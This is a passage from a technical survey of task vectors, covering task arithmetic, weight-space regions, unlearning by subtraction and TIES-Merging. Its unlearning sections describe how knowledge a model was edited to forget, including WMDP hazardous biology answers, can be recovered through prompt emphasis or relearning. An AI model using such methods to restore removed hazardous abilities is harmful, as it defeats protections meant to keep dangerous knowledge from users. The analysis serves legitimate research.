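This gives the cosine between two task vectors a concrete meaning. Suppose both have length L and the angle between them is θ. If the noise parts are at right angles to μ and to each other, then

τ₁·τ₂ = |μ|² = L² cos θ.

The cosine is therefore the fraction of the squared length that the two runs share. A cosine of 0.5 means they share half of it.

The same equation shows how to get closer to the centre with only two models. Their average, m = (τ₁ + τ₂)/2, has squared length L²(1 + cos θ)/2. The point on the line from the base model through m that lies closest to μ is t·m, where

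t = μ·m / |m|² = 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ).

With a cosine of 0.5, t is 0.67, so the best estimate lies a third of the way from the average to the base model. Jang and colleagues compute this estimate separately for each layer. With two fine-tuned models, their method outperformed an earlier averaging method that used 48.

In the convex-hull test, if the n fine-tuned models lie on such a shell and the weights αᵢ are uniformly random, a sampled model is typically only 1/√(n + 1) times as far from the average as a fine-tuned model is. This ratio is 0.41 for five models and 0.13 for 60. The samples that Gueta and colleagues drew therefore probably came from near the middle of the hull and provide little evidence about the rest of it, although the interpolation tests cover some of its edges.

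### The centroid as a starting point

The middle of a region might be a better starting point for further training than the base model if it holds information that several models share. Gueta and colleagues tested this on the 12 General datasets. For each dataset, they averaged all the models tuned on the other datasets to get a centroid, then trained from there with BitFit, a method that changes only the network's bias terms. Mean accuracy was 65.54% starting from the centroid and 61.51% starting from the base model. The centroid did better on nine datasets, about the same on two and worse on one.

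Gueta and colleagues report the gain inconsistently. It is 4.04 points in the main text and works out to 4.03 from the full results, but it is 3.06 in the abstract, including the published version. The lower figure doesn't match the results for individual datasets.

Most of the gain came from three related NLI datasets. RTE gained 11.2 points, MNLI 9.9 and QNLI 8.9, while the other nine datasets gained an average of 2.0. The averaged models excluded those tuned on the target dataset but included those tuned on closely related ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that related tasks help each other than that a general language region is a good starting point. The baseline was also weak. BitFit from the base model reached only 53% on MNLI, well below full fine-tuning.

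Gueta and colleagues report a much larger gain, 10.66 points, when training on at most 1,000 examples. This figure is probably wrong, because the centroid's scores in that experiment match its scores with the full training data to two decimal places on all 12 datasets. Someone may have copied the row by mistake, in which case the gain compares a base model trained on at most 1,000 examples with a centroid trained on the full data.

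### One region or several

Juneja and colleagues found two clusters among BERT models tuned on MNLI, which seems to contradict the single MNLI region. They also found separate clusters among models that judge whether sentences are grammatical. Gueta and colleagues mention the disagreement but do not resolve it.

The two groups used different base models and different tests. Gueta and colleagues fitted a new classifier at each point, which could hide a barrier. They also tested only five MNLI models and averaged over the ten pairs. Juneja and colleagues chose from a larger pool, taking the five models that best resisted a word-overlap shortcut and the five that resisted it least. The cluster that relied on the shortcut was the smaller one, so five models trained with random seeds could easily include few or none from it.

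Juneja and colleagues also show why testing pairs of models is not enough. On a plane through three models from the same cluster, the loss rose somewhat in the centre, even though it stayed low along the lines between the models. They therefore defined a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any segment of the line between two models. It detects rises in loss along part of the line that the usual calculation can miss because it compares every point only with the two ends.

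The disagreement matters because ordinary MNLI test data does little to distinguish models that rely on word overlap from models that rely on syntax. A region where every model has low MNLI loss could therefore contain models that behave differently on unusual sentences. The safest reading is that fine-tuning on one dataset leads to a small number of regions, often just one.

### Regions in large language models

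RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, and later work on larger models both supports and complicates the idea of regions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) ran the most direct test in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They trained 18 language models on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or copying the input. They learned one vector per layer and added it to the activations at every position, leaving the weights unchanged. On a separate set of 17 tasks, this method matched the accuracy of LoRA.

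For each behaviour, they trained the vectors with three seeds and tested points on the lines between the results. The worst of these points kept a median of 99% of the gain, so the seeds had found the same region. A vector kept at least 90% of its gain when they multiplied its length by anything from 0.80 to 1.34, or rotated it by up to 34 degrees. For vectors that gave the model a trait, such as a persona, the rotation limit fell to 13 degrees when they rotated towards the vector for another trait. The regions are therefore bounded, as Gueta and colleagues found, and narrower in the directions that lead to competing behaviours. But the space of these vectors has far fewer dimensions than weight space, so the regions of full fine-tuned weights could have a different shape.

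Chen and colleagues studied the weights directly and described a nested arrangement similar to that of Gueta's group. Pre-training creates a broad basin for basic language ability, and later training creates narrower basins nearby for skills such as maths and coding. The basins become larger and more distinct as models grow, and the landscape of a model with half a billion weights was still a smooth slope. In Llama and Qwen, the coding basin was smaller than the basic one, so they expect further fine-tuning to damage coding first. However, they examined the weights around individual models and did not test whether separately tuned models share a basin.

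The weakest part of the original argument is the claim about the general region. Gueta and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models only with random changes to the base model, scaled to the average length of a task vector. They chose this noise to avoid obviously broken networks, but outperforming it is still a weak test for a model with 120 million weights.

In larger models, random changes can be surprisingly good. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and measured what they call solution density,

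δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the probability that random noise ε raises the score s by at least m. The density rose steadily from half a billion to 32 billion weights. Most of the improved models were specialists that did better on some tasks and worse on others. Picking the best random changes did nothing for a GPT-2 model of about RoBERTa's size, so the random baseline in the 2023 experiment was probably much weaker than it would be today.

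Some of these improvements are shallow. Gan and Isola combined the answers of the best 50 random variants of a three-billion-weight model on a set of school maths problems. Correcting the answer format contributed 19.0 percentage points to the improvement, and solving problems the original model had got wrong contributed 12.3.

Random directions are almost at right angles, so the task vectors of two models that specialize in the same task through random weight changes would have a cosine close to zero, even though both models do well. This is consistent with the finding that fine-tuned models cluster, but it means a model can be good at a task without being in the cluster. Similar training is a more reliable sign of similar task vectors than similar ability is.

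The findings of Gan and Isola are harder to reconcile with the flat basins of Chen and colleagues. For one seven-billion-weight model and a safety benchmark, Chen's group calculated with 99% confidence that the score stays at its best value in more than 90% of random directions, at a noise level ten times the one that Gan and Isola used to measure density. Part of the difference may come from the choice of test, since a score already near its maximum has little room to rise, while a maths score has more. Gan and Isola also searched many random changes for the best ones, whereas Chen's group looked at typical changes. The search can't fully explain the difference, though, because Gan and Isola report tasks on which most random changes helped.

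Gröger and colleagues suggest that a random change succeeds when it lands in a behaviour's region, which should be more likely if the region is wide. They repeated the random search on their nine behaviours. In the eight models where the search ever succeeded, it did so for none of the behaviours whose regions were in the narrowest quarter and for 17% of those in the widest quarter. This supports the explanation, although region width accounts for only some of the variation.

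### Shared subspaces

In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that many fine-tuned models have in common. They fine-tuned an image generator more than 60,000 times, each time to depict a different person, and modelled the resulting weights as a subspace called weights2weights. A random point in the subspace gave a model that depicts a new, realistic person, and moving in certain directions changed the person's appearance, for example by adding a beard. A model's position in this subspace determines what it depicts, whereas the models sampled in the RoBERTa experiments all did the same task well.

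Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make the broader claim that the weights of models trained for different tasks vary mostly along a few shared directions. They analysed 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each for a different task, and found that 16 or fewer directions per layer captured most of the variation. Adapters rebuilt from these directions still worked, including adapters for tasks left out of the analysis. They also estimated a shared subspace from about 500 image models and used it to rebuild five others, whose average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

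The image result is hard to interpret because Kaushik and colleagues analysed full weights after removing only an average for each feature. Models that started from the same base could look alike just because they share it. LoRA adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the change from the base weights.

A shared subspace is compatible with the steep edges that Gueta and colleagues found. Different tasks could use the same few directions in different amounts, with a bounded region for each task inside the common subspace. Because the subspace fits every task, the information that identifies a particular task is in each model's coordinates, which Kaushik and colleagues keep separately for each model.

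### Similar task vectors and related tasks

If similar data produces similar task vectors, researchers might use the vectors to identify related tasks. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the cosine similarity of LoRA weights in three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text. The weights were most similar for comparing images, solving jigsaws and matching art styles. All three tasks involve several images at once, so the similarity could reflect a shared skill or just a shared input format. The analysis covers only one matrix, in the final layer.

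How clearly fine-tuned models group by domain depends heavily on whether their weights or their activations are compared. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) tuned LoRA adapters in five domains, including law, maths and medicine. They rated each grouping with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 for models placed in the wrong group to 1 for tight, well-separated groups. The adapters' raw weights scored −0.043, so they did not group by domain. Changes in the models' activations on a few generic prompts scored 0.614.

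This result does not show that the RoBERTa clusters fail to replicate, because raw adapter weights are not task vectors. LoRA stores each weight difference as two matrices, B and A, and many pairs of matrices have the same product BA. For example, the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 2) equals the column (4, 2) times the row (0.5, 1). Two adapters can therefore make the same change to the model while their stored numbers look unrelated. A fair comparison would use the products BA.

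Even a proper comparison of task vectors may not predict whether training on one task helps with another. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 15 roles from nine games played in text, such as giving or guessing clues in Taboo. They compared weight differences one matrix at a time. If V_i and V_j hold the top k singular vectors on the input side of two weight differences, their overlap is

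(1/k) ‖V_iᵀV_j‖_F²,

which is 0 when the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 when they span the same subspace.

With k = 5, the average overlap was 0.406 for two roles in the same game and 0.239 for roles in different games. Same-game overlap was higher in all 96 matrices examined. Random subspaces would have an overlap of about 0.0015, so training on even unrelated games changed the model in partly similar ways. Learning the general format of these dialogues could account for some of the similarity.

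But overlap predicted transfer poorly. The roles of describing a grid of characters to another player and asking questions to compare two grids had an overlap of 0.447, and training on either raised the score on the other, by 10.0 and 6.9 points. The two Taboo roles had an overlap of 0.357, but training on either lowered the score on the other, by 13.3 and 12.5 points. In another pair, with an overlap of 0.165, training on the first role raised the score on the second by 20.0 points, while training on the second lowered the score on the first by 12.9.

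These examples come from only five pairs, and each role had only about 20 test games, so the exact sizes of the gains and losses are uncertain. A more basic problem is that overlap and cosine similarity are the same in both directions, so they cannot distinguish one-way transfer, where one task helps another but not the reverse, from mutual transfer. Momentè and colleagues conclude that similar weight changes identify the game and role a model trained on, but that finding out what transfers still requires playing the games.

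## Computing, subtracting and adding task vectors

Editing a model with a task vector takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and no further training. If θ is the model to edit, the new weights are

θ_new = θ + λτ,

where λ is the scaling coefficient. Applied to the base model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and smaller positive values give points on the line between the two. To subtract, Ilharco and colleagues reverse the vector and keep λ positive, so subtracting at λ = 1 means θ − τ.

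Take a base model with the weights (1.0, 0.5, −0.2). Fine-tuning on task A gives (1.3, 0.5, −0.1), and fine-tuning on task B gives (1.0, 0.1, −0.2). The task vectors are

τ_A = (0.3, 0, 0.1) and τ_B = (0, −0.4, 0).

Subtracting A from the base model at λ = 1 gives (0.7, 0.5, −0.3). Adding both vectors at λ = 0.5 gives (1.15, 0.3, −0.15), which is the average of the two fine-tuned models.

Researchers choose λ by trying several values on validation data, which is kept out of training. For image models, Ilharco and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. When subtracting, they used the largest value at which the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. For language models, they used the largest value that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's.

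This rule partly guarantees good control scores, so the informative result is how far the target task's score falls before the control task's score reaches the maximum drop the rule allows.

### Subtraction

Tanwar and colleagues subtracted their vectors from fine-tuned models, which restored the weights from before fine-tuning. Ilharco's group instead subtracted vectors from the base model and got weights that no training run had produced.

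Their image experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. A new task requires no new output layer, so the subtraction can cover every weight that fine-tuning changed. The eight target tasks included recognising cars, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. The control task was ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. These are the results for ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP models.

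| Model | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector added | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. Editing the model with either vector left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9%, but the random vector lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, while subtracting the task vector lowered it by 45.8. The effect therefore comes from the direction of the edit. Subtraction also worked better in larger models. In the smallest, ViT-B/32, it lowered target accuracy from 48.3% to 24.0%.

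Gradient ascent trains a model to do worse by increasing its loss, and here it ruined the model. The comparison is unfair because Ilharco and colleagues tuned λ for the task vector but ran gradient ascent for as long as ordinary fine-tuning. In an appendix, they moved the weights only partway from the base model to the gradient-ascent model and got better trade-offs than with subtraction. Reversing an ordinary task vector is therefore not the best way to make these models forget, even among simple edits to the weights.

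Results also varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on SUN397, a dataset of scenes. SUN397 resembles ImageNet, the control task, so preserving accuracy on ImageNet might have preserved it on SUN397 too. Ilharco and colleagues tested this by removing the overlapping classes from ImageNet, and accuracy on SUN397 was still 48.1%.

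They found that the gain from fine-tuning was a better predictor of the loss from subtraction. Tasks that gained more tended to lose more. If the base model is already good at a task, fine-tuning adds little and the task vector is a poor guide to what the ability depends on. This limits the method, since developers would often want to remove abilities that are already strong. For example, fine-tuning only slightly improved celebrity recognition, and subtraction removed less of that ability than of the ability to read text in images.

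To make a language model less toxic, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments rated as highly toxic and subtracted the resulting vector from the base model. A classifier then scored 1,000 texts that each version wrote in response to a prompt meant to encourage toxicity. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector changed neither figure. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2.

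That is a drop from 48 toxic texts to 8, too large to be chance. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 Small, where the number fell from 37 to 25. On the hardest prompts from a separate toxicity benchmark, the edited models still had plenty of room to improve.

### Addition

Ilharco and colleagues next added the vectors for the eight image tasks, using one scaling coefficient for the whole sum. They reported normalised accuracy, which is the edited model's accuracy on a task divided by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. Models built from two vectors averaged 98.9% on their two tasks.

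They also tried all 256 subsets of the vectors and scored each result on all eight tasks. With all eight vectors, the best model reached 91.2%. By the same measure, the unedited ViT-L/14 scores about 69%, and a model trained on all eight datasets together scored 99.4%. Adding vectors is therefore less accurate than joint training, but it requires neither that training nor access to the original data. Adding every available vector was often not the best choice, so testing subsets can help.

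The best λ varied considerably, but values from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best. Adding the vectors at full strength probably moves the model too far. If n task vectors have the same length L and are at right angles to each other, their sum has length √n·L. For eight vectors that is 2.8L, which puts the merged model nearly three times as far from the base model as any of the fine-tuned models. Scaling by 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the distance to between 0.85L and 1.4L, but each task's vector is then added at half strength or less.

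Addition also worked with language models that other people had trained. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5, a model that turns one text into another, fine-tuned for tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. Models made by merging two of these versions kept 96.7% of the separate versions' performance on average, though results varied more than in the image experiments.

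Using public models to improve a single task produced much smaller gains. The researchers fine-tuned T5 on four tasks from GLUE, then searched 427 public checkpoints for one whose task vector would help. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. Scores rose by 0.8 points on detecting paraphrases, 0.7 on judging grammar, and 0.2 on each of the other two tasks, though gains of 0.2 are too small to mean much.

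### Analogies

Combining addition and subtraction makes it possible to aim for a task with no training data of its own. If A is to B as C is to D, then

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A).

The difference τ_B − τ_A should capture what changes between A and B, and the method assumes that the same change turns C into D.

Suppose a developer has labelled Amazon reviews and wants a sentiment classifier for Yelp, where the reviews have no labels. Ilharco and colleagues trained one T5 model on Amazon sentiment and two more just to predict text, one on Amazon reviews and the other on Yelp reviews. They then estimated the missing vector as

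τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text).

They also ran the experiment with the two sites swapped.

| Target | T5 size | Tuned on the other site | Analogy | Tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Yelp | Base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Yelp | Large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Amazon | Small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Amazon | Base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
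| Amazon | Large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The analogy beat the model trained on the other site every time and closed between 20% and 79% of the gap to a model trained on the target. But the gap was small, at most 0.7 points for the largest model. The researchers also searched over 121 combinations of two scaling coefficients, one for the sentiment vector and one for the two text vectors. This search requires some validation data and may account for part of the small gains.

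A second experiment used photographs and sketches of the same 125 classes of object, split into two groups. If one group were lions and the other dogs, one could recognise sketches of lions by taking the vector for sketches of dogs, adding the vector for photographs of lions and subtracting the vector for photographs of dogs. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points on average, about as much as it would from collecting and labelling 100 training examples.

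Nearly all of that gain came from target sets of sketches, where accuracy rose by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 0.5 for photographs. Ilharco and colleagues compared the analogy only with the unedited base model, so the sketch vector might have produced most of the gain by itself. The review experiment is better evidence, because its baseline is the model that the analogy starts from.

The most striking analogy result has a similar weakness. CLIP learned separately to label pictures of queens, men and women as "something". Applying the task vector combination queen + man − woman then made the largest model label 100% of pictures of kings as "something". But a model that had only learned to label queens as "something" might well label kings that way too.

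Later tests have applied analogies to larger shifts. *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies* (2026) starts from a model trained on computer-generated Spanish handwriting and adds the difference in weights between models for real and synthetic Italian handwriting. It reports competitive results on real handwriting without training on any from the target language.

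*Domain Arithmetic* (2026) uses the same idea for robot-control models that have to work in a changed environment. It subtracts the weight change for a task in the old environment from the weight change for a task in the new one, which leaves a "domain vector" for the environment. The two tasks don't have to match, but the method tends to work better when they are similar, presumably because more of the task-specific change cancels out.

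Analogies can also fail. *Exploring Task Analogies in Deep Models*, Bozzoli's 2025/26 master's thesis, tested them on DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of object in very different visual styles. One analogy took the change in style between detailed sketches and crude doodles of man-made objects and applied it to sketches of food. Plain arithmetic did badly on such large shifts. Bozzoli's explanation is that subtracting τ_A damages basic visual features that the new task still needs. Filtering τ_A weight by weight raised accuracy by up to 15% over the base model, but this requires a few examples from the target task.

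### Transferring reasoning in Qwen2.5

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried something similar with language models. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5, both tuned on the school maths problems of GSM8K, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. The difference between their weights was meant to contain the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning adds, without the knowledge both models had learned from the data. If both started from the same base model, its weights cancel:

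θ_RL − θ_SFT = τ_RL − τ_SFT.

Adding this difference to a third model is therefore an analogy. Zbeeb and colleagues added it to the official instruction-following version of Qwen2.5. GSM8K accuracy rose from 45.1% to 47.7% for the 1.5-billion-weight model and from 55.3% to 58.9% for the 7-billion-weight model.

The paper's main figures are higher, at 50.0% and 60.3%, but the prompts in those runs also told the model to think step by step. The unedited model had no such instruction, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the vector. Each result comes from a single run, and in another experiment the unedited smaller model scored 45.7% on the same problems. A gain of 2.6 points is larger than the difference between that model's two unedited scores, but not by much.

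Subtracting the vector from the smaller model cut its accuracy to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability, but the drop could partly reflect general damage to the model. The evidence would be more convincing if they had also subtracted a random vector of the same length or tested the model on a task that doesn't require reasoning.

### Angles, learning rates and early directions

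Ilharco and colleagues found that the CLIP task vectors for different tasks were mostly nearly orthogonal. Vectors for the related tasks of recognizing handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs were more similar to each other, and so were those for the two satellite datasets. The researchers suggest that the vectors can be added with little interference because they are nearly orthogonal.

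The near-right angles between task vectors can't be the full explanation. A random vector is also nearly at right angles to every task vector, yet adding one still lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet score by 2.6 points. When two vectors are at right angles, adding one doesn't move the model forwards or backwards along the other, but it can still change the network's outputs on the other task, because those outputs are not a simple sum of the weights.

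As the learning rate used in fine-tuning rose, accuracy fell for individual models and fell faster for models built by adding their task vectors. A fine-tuned model can therefore perform well by itself and still yield a poor task vector. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the uneven results with public language models, whose training they didn't control. The random seed made little difference. They trained five models on MNIST and five on satellite images with different seeds, and all 25 combinations performed similarly.

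The direction of a task vector settles early in fine-tuning. Vectors saved partway through soon pointed in almost the same direction as the final one, and the accuracy of a model built from two of them levelled off after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps. This fits the finding by Gueta and colleagues that a few hundred examples are enough for models to group by dataset. Someone who only needs a vector for arithmetic can therefore often stop training early.

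### Why extrapolation works for one group and fails for the other

Subtracting a task vector from the base model extrapolates the straight line from the fine-tuned model to a point beyond the base model. Ilharco's group found that this works well, while Gueta's group found that extrapolated models soon become useless. The results are compatible because the groups followed different lines, went different distances and defined success in nearly opposite ways.

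Gueta and colleagues extended lines through pairs of fine-tuned models. These models seem to lie near the edge of their region, so the lines soon left it. Subtraction starts from the base model, which is not at the edge of the target task's region, and the resulting model doesn't need to stay inside that region.

The distances also differ greatly. Suppose two task vectors have length L and a cosine of 0.5. A point s times the distance between the two models beyond one of them is then

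√(1 + s + s²) · L

from the base model. That is 1.7L at s = 1 and about 31L at s = 31, the farthest point that Gueta and colleagues tested. Subtraction with λ no greater than 1 never goes farther than L, the distance of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Gueta's group found that random steps of about this size from the centre of a region did little harm, which fits the small ImageNet losses in the CLIP experiments.

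Different definitions of success explain the conflict better than distance does, since Gueta and colleagues saw the loss rise even a short distance past the fine-tuned models. They called an extrapolated model a failure if it had a high loss on the data its parent models had learned from, but subtraction aims for poor performance on that data. Both groups therefore found that moving the wrong way along a line makes a model worse at the task. Ilharco's group also found that the model's other abilities mostly survive over a short distance.

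They also measured failure differently. Under the generalised loss that Gueta and colleagues used, failure meant that even a fresh classifier could not extract the answer from the network's features. Ilharco and colleagues left CLIP's classifier fixed, so accuracy could fall because the features no longer matched the classifier, even if they still contained everything needed for the task.

### Side effects and repeated subtraction

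In newer language models, the side effects of subtracting a task vector depend on how closely other material resembles the target. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) subtracted a LoRA task vector for one book from Phi-3-small, a model with seven billion weights. It measured the effect with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a reference text's wording appears in the same order in the model's output. The score fell by 55.6% for the target book and by 20.7% for a less related one. The paper reports a 52.3% fall for a closely related book, but its published scores, 0.269 before and 0.156 after, give a fall of about 42%. With either figure, the score for the closely related book fell at least twice as much as the score for the less related one.

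This might be welcome if the aim is to remove a whole subject, but it is a problem if the aim is to remove one text and keep similar ones. It also means that a distant control task makes subtraction look more selective than it is. ImageNet accuracy, for example, is a poor measure of the effect on the tasks most like the one removed.

Developers may also have to handle a series of removal requests over time. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that subtraction converges, and argues that it is therefore less likely than gradient ascent to remove too much in response to a single request. However, the damage to the model's general usefulness builds up over successive requests, probably in part because the model ends up farther from its original weights. Subtracting nine mutually perpendicular vectors of length L moves it 3L from where it began,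 well beyond the range in which single subtractions were safe.

Later subtractions can also undo earlier ones. If one request lowers a weight by 0.3 and the next raises it by 0.2, only a third of the first change remains. *CATA* (2026) warns that such conflicts can bring back removed knowledge, and filters out the conflicting parts before combining the vectors.

### Erased or suppressed

A model that stops giving the right answer may have lost the information or may still contain it without using it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines these two outcomes for image classifiers. Deletion removes class-specific features from every layer, while suppression leaves them in the middle layers but keeps them from affecting the output.

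To show that a model still contains information after a task vector is subtracted, researchers have to recover that information without supplying it. Adding the vector back restores the base model exactly, but the missing information could have come from the vector. Retraining on the forgotten data has the same problem, because the data contains the information.

The CLIP results already contain one sign of suppression. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so a model that could not tell them apart at all would still be right about 10% of the time. After subtraction, ViT-L/14 was right 2.7% of the time. Accuracy that far below chance is possible only if the model's answers still depend on which digit is in the picture. The edit seems to have steered the model away from the correct label without destroying its ability to distinguish digits.

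Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They tested six unlearning methods, including task vector subtraction, on versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 14 billion weights. For subtraction, they trained a model further on the material to forget, then moved the original weights the same distance in the opposite direction. The material was recent BBC news, the Harry Potter books and the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

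They then tried to recover the forgotten answers by changing only the prompt. For each question, they deleted words one at a time to find which ones had mattered most to the original model's correct answer. They repeated some of those words at the end of the question, with an instruction to focus on them. Apart from the occasional "how" or "what", the added words came from the question, so they did not reveal the answer. For comparison, they sampled several answers to the unchanged question.

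| Material | Recovered by repeated sampling | Recovered by emphasising words |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Harry Potter | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| WMDP biology | 41.0% | 65.2% |

Subtraction had the highest recovery rate from emphasis of all six methods on all three sets. Since the weights stayed the same, the edited models must still have contained many of the answers.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tried different combinations of words for each question, and repeated attempts at a multiple-choice test like WMDP will sometimes hit the right option by luck, which weakens that result in particular. A lucky guess is much less likely for an open question about a news story, but the news and Harry Potter figures are all whole sixths, which suggests they are based on a small number of forgotten questions. A high recovery rate might also mean that the subtraction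 was too weak. Increasing λ may not help, because Zhang and colleagues found that stronger unlearning tends to make models ignore the whole prompt and produce nonsense.

Jang, Lee and colleagues looked for suppression inside image classifiers, testing 12 unlearning methods but not task vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into separate features, to find the features that identified the forgotten class. When they pushed those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model, the correct answers returned for most methods, often in more than 80% of cases.

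This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the restored values come from the original model's response to the same image and so carry information about the class. The experiment shows that the later layers can still use those features, but not that the unlearned model still produces them. Even a model retrained from the pre-trained weights without the forgotten class recovered at least 95.7% of the answers on one dataset. Jang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to general features left over from pre-training. If so, removing what a model learned in fine-tuning is not enough to delete a class it could recognise before fine-tuning.

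For someone trying to keep an ability out of a released model, the distinction may matter less than how easily the ability comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that existing unlearning methods mainly change the dominant directions in a language model's activations, and that further training easily reverses those changes. The finding is about unlearning in general, but subtraction seems especially vulnerable because it moves the weights along a direction that fine-tuning on the same data finds within a few hundred steps. A short training run could probably move them back. An attacker may not need the forgotten data, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which training on unrelated material brought unlearned content back.

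## Interference between task vectors and how merging methods reduce it

Adding two task vectors together lowers accuracy very little, but the loss grows as more are added. In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024), Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues extended the eight image tasks used by Ilharco's group to 14 and then 20. The table gives average accuracy for the CLIP model ViT-B/32. The last column shows the merged model's gain over the base model as a share of the gain from fine-tuning on each task separately.

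| Tasks | Base model | Vectors added | Fine-tuned separately | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.4% | 70.8% | 92.8% | 50% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 65.4% | 90.9% | 24% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 60.6% | 91.3% | 13% |

Normalised accuracy makes this decline look much smaller. With 20 tasks, the merged model scores 66.8% on that measure, but the unedited base model would score about 61%. The larger ViT-L/14 kept more of the gain, 65% with 8 tasks and 30% with 20.

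### Sources of interference

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, attribute interference to conflicts over individual weights. If fine-tuning on task A raises a weight by 0.6 and fine-tuning on task B lowers it by 0.4, adding the two task vectors raises it by only 0.2, and neither task gets the change it learned. These sign conflicts remained when the researchers kept only the largest 20% of entries in each vector by magnitude. They occurred even between two models fine-tuned on the same task, and became more common as the number of models grew.

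Fine-tuning also changes many weights slightly, with little effect on the task. If one task needs a large change to a weight and seven others barely move it, averaging the eight vectors shrinks that change to about an eighth of its size. Summing the vectors avoids this, but the merged model keeps the small, useless changes from every task.

Two task vectors can also interfere without changing any of the same weights. Suppose task A's weight difference has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and task B's has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is zero, but both matrices act on the first input coordinate, so B's change also affects task A's inputs. For the input (1, 0), A's change alone gives (1, 0), while the sum gives (1, 1). In terms of singular vectors, the two matrices have different output directions but the same input direction.

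Wang and colleagues showed that task vectors can interfere even when they change different weights. They fine-tuned eight models, each on a different random eighth of the weights, so no two task vectors changed the same weight. The merged model's normalised accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 77.0% when the models being merged had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Sign conflicts may still do harm in ordinary models, but preventing them didn't help here.

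### TIES-Merging

TIES-Merging has three steps. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the entries largest in magnitude and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then elects the sign with the larger total magnitude across the trimmed vectors. Finally, it averages only the nonzero entries for that weight that have the elected sign.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
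| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| A after trimming | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B after trimming | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − |
| TIES result | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Plain mean | 0.1 | 0.175 | −0.125 |

The method then multiplies the result by a scaling coefficient and adds it to the base model. For weight 1, the merged model gets A's full change and nothing from B, because electing a sign resolves the conflict in favour of one task.

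Yadav and colleagues found that, with tuned scaling coefficients, TIES beat plain addition by 3.5 points on eight image tasks with ViT-B/32 and by 3.6 points on seven language tasks with T5-large. The language result may depend on the checkpoints. When Wang and colleagues used different T5-large checkpoints for the same seven tasks, TIES scored 69.6% and addition scored 71.9%.

Part of the effect comes from the size of the merged vector. In the example, the TIES result has length 0.70, which is longer than either A or B and three times as long as the plain mean. When Yadav and colleagues removed one component of the method at a time, fixing the scaling coefficient at 1 lowered T5-base's score the most, by 2.5 points. Skipping the trimming lowered it by 1.5 points and skipping the election by 1.4.

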